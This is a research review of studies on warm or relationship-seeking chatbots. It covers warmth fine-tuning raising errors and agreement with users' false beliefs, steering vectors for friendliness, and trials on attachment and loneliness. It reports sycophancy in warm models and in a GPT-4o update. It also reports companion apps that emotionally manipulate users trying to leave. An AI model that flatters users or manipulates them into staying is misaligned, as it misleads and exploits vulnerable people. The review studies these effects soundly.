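Sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, a difference the average obscures. Doing worse with sad users is a real risk for some warm models, but the experiment doesn't show that it is true of warm models in general.

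To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to the question, as when a user asks for the capital of France and suggests London. In the preprint's analysis, the warm models' error rate was 11.0 percentage points higher than the originals' with a false belief and 7.6 points higher without one. Warmth training therefore added about 3.4 points of sycophancy on top of a general loss of accuracy. The original models also gave in to false beliefs, but less often.

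### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning a model's tone can also damage its other abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm versions on two standard benchmarks, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on both benchmarks, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. General damage therefore can't explain the results for the other four models. But MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right option may still give a misleading answer in conversation.

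Shorter answers could have raised the warm models' error rates, because the grader accepted any answer that contained the correct information somewhere. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Refusals may have distorted some comparisons, since Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them from scoring on every task except Disinfo. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and its warm copy only 50, so the warm copy was scored on some questions that the original had refused. This could explain at most about 4 points of the gap between the two on medical questions.

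As their most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So training on these conversations, or changing a model's style regardless of direction, was probably not enough to make the warm models less accurate.

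Comparing the warm and cold models doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, though. The instructions for the cold answers were to deliver information "efficiently and clearly", while those for the warm answers were to reassure users and validate their feelings. The cold models may have kept their accuracy because they learned to be direct, and a warm but equally direct model might have kept it too. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

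They also prompted the same three models to be warm, without training them. Qwen-32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B improved on plain questions, from 78.1% to 82.5%, and lost accuracy mainly when an angry or sad user also stated a false belief. So prompting a model to be warm can make it less accurate even without fine-tuning, but doesn't always.

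Shi and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they tried nearly the same prompt on two other models. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason in more detail, but its medical reasoning score halved.

### Why warmth might lead to agreement

People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm phrases therefore tend to come from writers who are reluctant to contradict others. A model that learned from such writing could contradict users less often once developers train it to use warm phrases, even if the new training examples are accurate.

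Reluctance to contradict the user can't explain all of the lost accuracy. It fits the results for false beliefs and for TruthfulQA, where the wrong answer is often a popular one. But the largest increase in mistakes was on medical questions, most of which contain no claim for the model to contradict, and Mistral-Small lost 15 points on plain questions. One warm model said that a quarter bottle of champagne is called a flute, though the correct answer, a piccolo, would not have upset anyone.

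Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the possibility that human raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training, and that fine-tuning for warmth amplifies what the model learned from them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from tests of 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models with only pre-training rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, whereas every model with post-training sometimes did.

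This suggests that training on human writing alone doesn't make a model give in. But a model without post-training is also bad at holding a conversation, so it may have the tendency and little opportunity to show it. The finding also doesn't establish that human raters are the cause, because post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well. Yao and colleagues did not vary warmth, so their results can't show whether it amplifies the tendency.

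### Did the training data cause the mistakes?

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the damage Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth came from the conversations used for training. The original experiment did not include models trained on the same conversations with unchanged answers. Shi and colleagues added this comparison, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

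Training on the unchanged answers was about as harmful as training on warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 9 points on TruthfulQA either way. On the four benchmarks both teams used, the warm models did better than those trained on unchanged answers in seven of twelve comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, varied chats and short test questions. A model trained on the chats may get worse at answering the questions, whatever the chats' tone.

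This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why the cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of chats. They may have done so because they were all much larger than the models Shi and colleagues trained, or because they were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. The unchanged answers also came from an early version of ChatGPT, and learning from a weaker model could lower accuracy by itself. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. Training all five of their models on the unchanged answers would be the most direct way to settle the dispute.

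The new study also provides little evidence on whether warmth causes sycophancy. Its test uses questions about opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Even before fine-tuning, the three models chose the user's stated opinion 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth training could have raised that rate only slightly.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Most of the losses disappeared, even when the training answers were warm. But warm training still lowered scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the training answers instead had a tone suited to each task, MASK scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

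With only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the pattern supports part of Ibrahim and colleagues' argument, because warmth seems to have changed the models' answers under pressure more than their underlying knowledge. Shi and colleagues' statement that "warmth is not the root cause" is plausible for the general loss of accuracy but too strong when applied to honesty.

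Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that users' emotional remarks harm warm models' performance more than that of other models. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the test questions and found no consistent sign that scores dropped more for warm models than for the originals. In medical reasoning, the original Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 43% to 29%, while its warm version's score fell only from 53% to 49%.

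### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Using warmth only where it helps can limit the damage. In the training data with varied tone, Shi and colleagues made answers direct for mathematics, firm where users needed correcting, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but remained very low. The same model lost 11 points on a programming test. Models trained to be warm everywhere scored higher for empathy in nearly every comparison, so a selective tone makes models somewhat less warm.

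Pushing a model towards accuracy can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Kimi K3, in 390 conversations that encouraged too much agreement and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Without special instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that stressed facts reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them then failed to validate deserving users significantly more often. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of the four models tested with it.

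94% of the sycophantic failures that *FIGS* cites came after the model's first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only single replies, so they may have underestimated how sycophantic warm models are in longer conversations.

An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this as a sign that the trade-off already affects real chatbots. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the aim as a more "intuitive and effective" personality, not specifically a warmer one, so the episode doesn't show that warmth caused the problem.

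A few months later, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as saying that internal tests found "no rise in sycophancy". OpenAI gave no figures in its announcement and called the changes subtle, giving "Good question" as an example. A little friendliness may well be harmless, even if talking like a user's closest friend is not.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They haven't tested either idea. Warmth training can also make a model less safe in other ways, and this appears to depend partly on how developers build the training data.

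### Warmth or deference?

Changing a chatbot's tone can unintentionally change the content of its answers. This is the experiment's main lesson for research on social perception, and it holds even if the training data caused part of the loss. People judge warmth and competence separately, but developers can't assume they can raise one without affecting the other. The problem may extend beyond warmth. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving models a persona usually improved their task performance but made them follow exact instructions less reliably.

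It is less certain which quality of tone caused the mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the warm answers under instructions to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with informal language, frequent use of "we" and validation of feelings. These instructions increased closeness as well as warmth. On Cheng and colleagues' scores, chatbot text that sounds closer nearly always sounds lower in status too, so the warm models probably also sounded more deferential. Deferential speakers, friendly or not, avoid contradicting people, so deference rather than warmth may have made the models agree with false beliefs.

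Ibrahim and colleagues did not vary status or gender association, so their results can't show whether warmth or deference leads a model to agree with false beliefs. Nor do the results show that a feminine-sounding chatbot is less accurate. Researchers could train one copy of a model to be warm but assertive and another to be cold but deferential. If the cold, deferential copy agreed with more false beliefs than the warm, assertive one, developers could keep the warmth and remove the deference.

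The experiment also didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more, noticed their mistakes or became dependent on them. Users may not notice a mistake that confirms what they already think. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people who received overly agreeable advice became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but still preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

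## Relationship-seeking chatbots and emotional dependence

People who talk for a month to a chatbot that behaves like a friend become somewhat more attached to it than people who talk to a reserved one, but the two groups end up about equally lonely and equally happy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found this by randomly assigning UK adults to versions of one model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). A third of the 2,028 people who signed up had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

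### Steering vectors

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for a multiplier. For example, if one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in v is 0.4 (both invented), the model continues with 2.4 when λ is 1, 2.2 when λ is 0.5, and 1.6 when λ is −1. Kirk and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive values make the model relationship-seeking, negative values make it relationship-avoiding, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

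To find v, they had language models write thousands of pairs of answers to the same message. The relationship-seeking answer might joke, express emotion, claim to have lived through something similar, confide in the user or show an interest in their life. The other answer was impersonal and formal. Training then worked much like direct preference optimisation, except that it adjusted only the vector and left the model itself alone:

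m = dβ × [ log( π(y₊ | h + dv) / π(y₊ | h) ) − log( π(y₋ | h + dv) / π(y₋ | h) ) ]

β and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), are the same as in DPO. Here y₊ is the relationship-seeking answer, y₋ is the reserved one, and d is 1 or −1 at random. When d is 1, training lowers the loss by making the relationship-seeking answer relatively more probable with the vector added. When d is −1, it lowers the loss by making the reserved answer relatively more probable with the vector subtracted. A single vector therefore works in both directions.

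Researchers could also have prompted the model to be friendly or reserved, but users can override a prompt. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, the prompted models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25, even at settings stronger than those in the trial. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more sociable, warm and human-like as λ rose, while their ratings of its coherence stayed about the same.

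### A month of conversations

Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that either remembered earlier chats or didn't. 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people talked to the model once and answered questions a month later.

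Each week, participants in the longer trial rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about the AI. The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
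| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions; using its information or advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

The evidence is strong for the first two differences and much weaker for reliance and self-disclosure (p ≈ 0.04 for each). None of the differences is large. Across all settings, average scores for understanding, distress and reliance were between 42 and 50, so the typical participant neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed.

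Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at the moderate friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that displays emotion or claims to have a past may put people off in a similar way. The exact peak is uncertain because the study had no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

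Ratings of sadness are easy to give, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but did not change their pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9).

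People were most likely to say goodbye to the moderately relationship-seeking version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

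Kirk and colleagues also write that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month as after a single chat. But 2.02 is an odds ratio, which would mean that 44% said goodbye after a month and roughly 28% after a single chat, or about 1.6 times as many. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and they may feel obliged to say goodbye to anything they have talked to twenty times.

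Relationship-seeking versions also made people 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single chat had no significant effect on this inclination a month later.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. Kirk and colleagues suspected that relationship-seeking chatbots could also separate liking from wanting. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting by separation distress.

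After the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. As expected, this advantage shrank over time, to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so both changes contributed about equally to the narrowing gap.

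Separation distress, which participants reported by rating the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster for relationship-seeking versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI permanently. People can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it, so a late rise in sadness is weaker evidence of growing desire than a steady one would be.

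Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell for them over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call it a sign of "dependency formation" when people want the AI more while liking it less, as 23% did. Relationship-seeking versions made this pattern more common by 4 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 23 people. Emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with policy debates with a reserved one.

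The label "forming a dependency" overstates what was measured, because these percentages depend only on the direction of each change. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 79 would count as forming a dependency. A 4-point difference between randomised groups is still a reason for concern, given how many people use chatbots.

### Why first impressions can mislead training

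Developers often train chatbots on preferences people express after a single answer or a short chat. Relationship-seeking is most appealing at that stage, so developers who rely on these preferences will overestimate how much regular users enjoy it. They may also mistake enjoyment for usefulness. Participants rated relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones (a difference of 0.22 points), both early and late in the month.

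However, collecting ratings for longer would not necessarily produce a reserved chatbot, because the relationship-seeking versions were still 4 points ahead at the end. Quick votes do not always favour friendliness either. In the preference data that Cheng and colleagues used for DumT, people tended to choose the less human-like answer, perhaps because many wanted information rather than conversation.

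Models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released in those years and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year. The median 2025 model matched a steering setting of about 0.28, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on first impressions could explain this trend, but companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose. The prompts came from material designed to distinguish relationship-seeking answers from relationship-avoiding ones, so the results show how models respond when there is an opening for friendship. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never give them that opening.

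### Little effect on well-being

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined these into a score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with relationship-avoiding versions, relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). They lifted people's mood slightly right after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the month.

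Kirk and colleagues stress that the relationship-seeking versions brought no lasting benefit. The same narrow intervals are also evidence against lasting harm, at least for an average adult over four weeks. The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one.

The topic seemed to matter slightly more than the AI's manner. People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who chatted only once, the policy debaters had improved and the others had stayed the same. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that discussing personal matters did no harm and only lacked the benefit of debating policy.

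### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

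The study, which 155 people completed, could reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or larger, so smaller effects on loneliness remain possible. Replika was not especially hard to give up. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of respondents had kept using it after the study, while 62% had kept playing the word games.

Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless find cause for concern in a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. People who began with a stronger desire to connect tended to anthropomorphise Replika more, attributing feelings and consciousness to it (a coefficient of 0.54). People who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger impact on their social lives (0.30). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

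This result is much weaker evidence of causation than a randomised effect. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, but their longing for company and their belief that Replika was conscious were not randomised. People who are enthusiastic about the app, or who simply give high ratings, could score high on both anthropomorphism and impact without one causing the other. The word games give some reason to suspect this. People who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported a larger impact on their social lives, with almost the same coefficient (0.31), even though seeing a word game as humanlike is unlikely to affect anyone's friendships.

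Participants also estimated "impact" themselves, and those who anthropomorphised Replika more thought its effects were more positive. Anthropomorphism made no detectable difference on the separate questionnaire about social health.

An experiment that varies how human a chatbot seems would test the mechanism better, and Kirk and colleagues ran something close to that. Using relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot for a month raised people's ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 11 points, but their social health hardly changed.

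### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

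People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four. Fang and colleagues did not assign the extra time, so this finding does not show that it caused the worse outcomes. People may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

### Trials from 2026

Several newer trials did compare using AI with using it less or not at all, and their results are more worrying. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in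 the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

That is strong evidence against prescribing daily personal conversations with a chatbot. But because the control group had no comparable task, it doesn't establish that the chatbot itself caused the harm. Dwelling on their personal lives in a diary every day might also make people lonelier.

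A smaller trial, reported in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), did include a diary. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the diary. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) objects that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

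Chatbots may increase loneliness even when people don't treat them as friends. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the fourteen-day group started using AI again.

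Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. If that explains the result, a colder tone would not solve the problem, because someone who can get a spreadsheet fixed by a chatbot with a colder tone still doesn't need to ask a colleague. However, the effect was small, and people who knew they were taking a break from AI may have made a special effort to be sociable.

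Studies that follow existing users find a similar pattern but can't separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those more involved with chatbots spent less time with people and had lower well-being. But that survey measured all three at once, so low well-being could have led people to withdraw and turn to the app. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a different year-long study that found links in both directions.

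### Evidence of benefits

The best evidence that companion chatbots help is that people feel less lonely right after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before the conversations and were about 7.6 points lower afterwards. De Freitas's later review describes the relief as short-term rather than lasting, because it did not build up from day to day.

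This is consistent with the French trial, because a conversation with a chatbot can briefly make someone feel better and still replace time with friends.

A chatbot's warmth seems to contribute to the short-term relief. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes an experiment in the same series that compared three chatbots. A useless one had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful one without empathy reduced it a little. One that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most, about as much as talking to another person. Developers who remove warmth to prevent attachment might therefore also reduce the relief.

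Chatbots built for mental health have had longer-lasting results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the well-being app Flourish on 486 students for six weeks. Students with the app reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students on a waiting list. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and expectations may explain part of the difference, since students on a waiting list have no reason to expect to feel better.

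ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which distressed students who used a conversational AI platform had less anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy. These programs aim to change what users do and think, so their success is not evidence that an ordinary chatbot helps by acting like a friend.

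### Which part of the manner matters?

Kirk and colleagues show that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but not which part of it does, because their vector changed warmth, humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure all at once. People might become attached because the AI is kind, because it confides in them, or because they half believe it has had experiences of its own.

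It also made the model more sycophantic. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a wider range than in the trial. Participants may therefore have felt understood partly because the AI agreed with them. This fits the earlier finding that training models to sound warmer can make them less accurate and more agreeable.

Kirk and colleagues also did not measure how feminine or how low in status each version sounded, so deference may have contributed too, as it may have in the models trained for warmth. To separate these qualities, researchers could compare a warm chatbot that never claims feelings or a past with a brusque one that claims both. If only the claims caused attachment, developers could drop them and keep the warmth.

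Users contribute to the relationship too. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, their impressions of it began to resemble their impressions of their own companions. The study had no control group, but it suggests that people used to AI companionship may come to see even a generic chatbot much as they see their companions.

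### Attachment and clinical dependence

De Freitas lists four marks of attachment: staying close to someone, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing on their support to face the world. Healthy relationships with partners and parents have all four, so attachment is not in itself an illness. Clinical dependence involves losing control over a habit and continuing it despite harm to one's health or livelihood.

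Hwang and colleagues list three signs that researchers borrow from work on addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour, they need more of it for the same effect, and they feel bad when it stops. Kirk and colleagues measured something like the third sign with their question about sadness, and found a modest average increase. They did not diagnose dependence, and their sessions of five to ten minutes on weekdays could hardly have produced severe overuse.

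Commercial companion apps have no such limits. De Freitas describes an audit of five, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics made people stay longer. In another study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

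Replika's users chose a companion app, and many may already have been lonely, so their closeness to it can't be attributed to its manner alone. But they are the people most at risk of dependence, and a trial of the general population includes few of them. Only 5% of the people Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used an AI designed for companionship. A developer would need to know whether an average rise of 6 points in separation distress means that nearly everyone became slightly sadder to stop using the chatbot or that a few people became much sadder.
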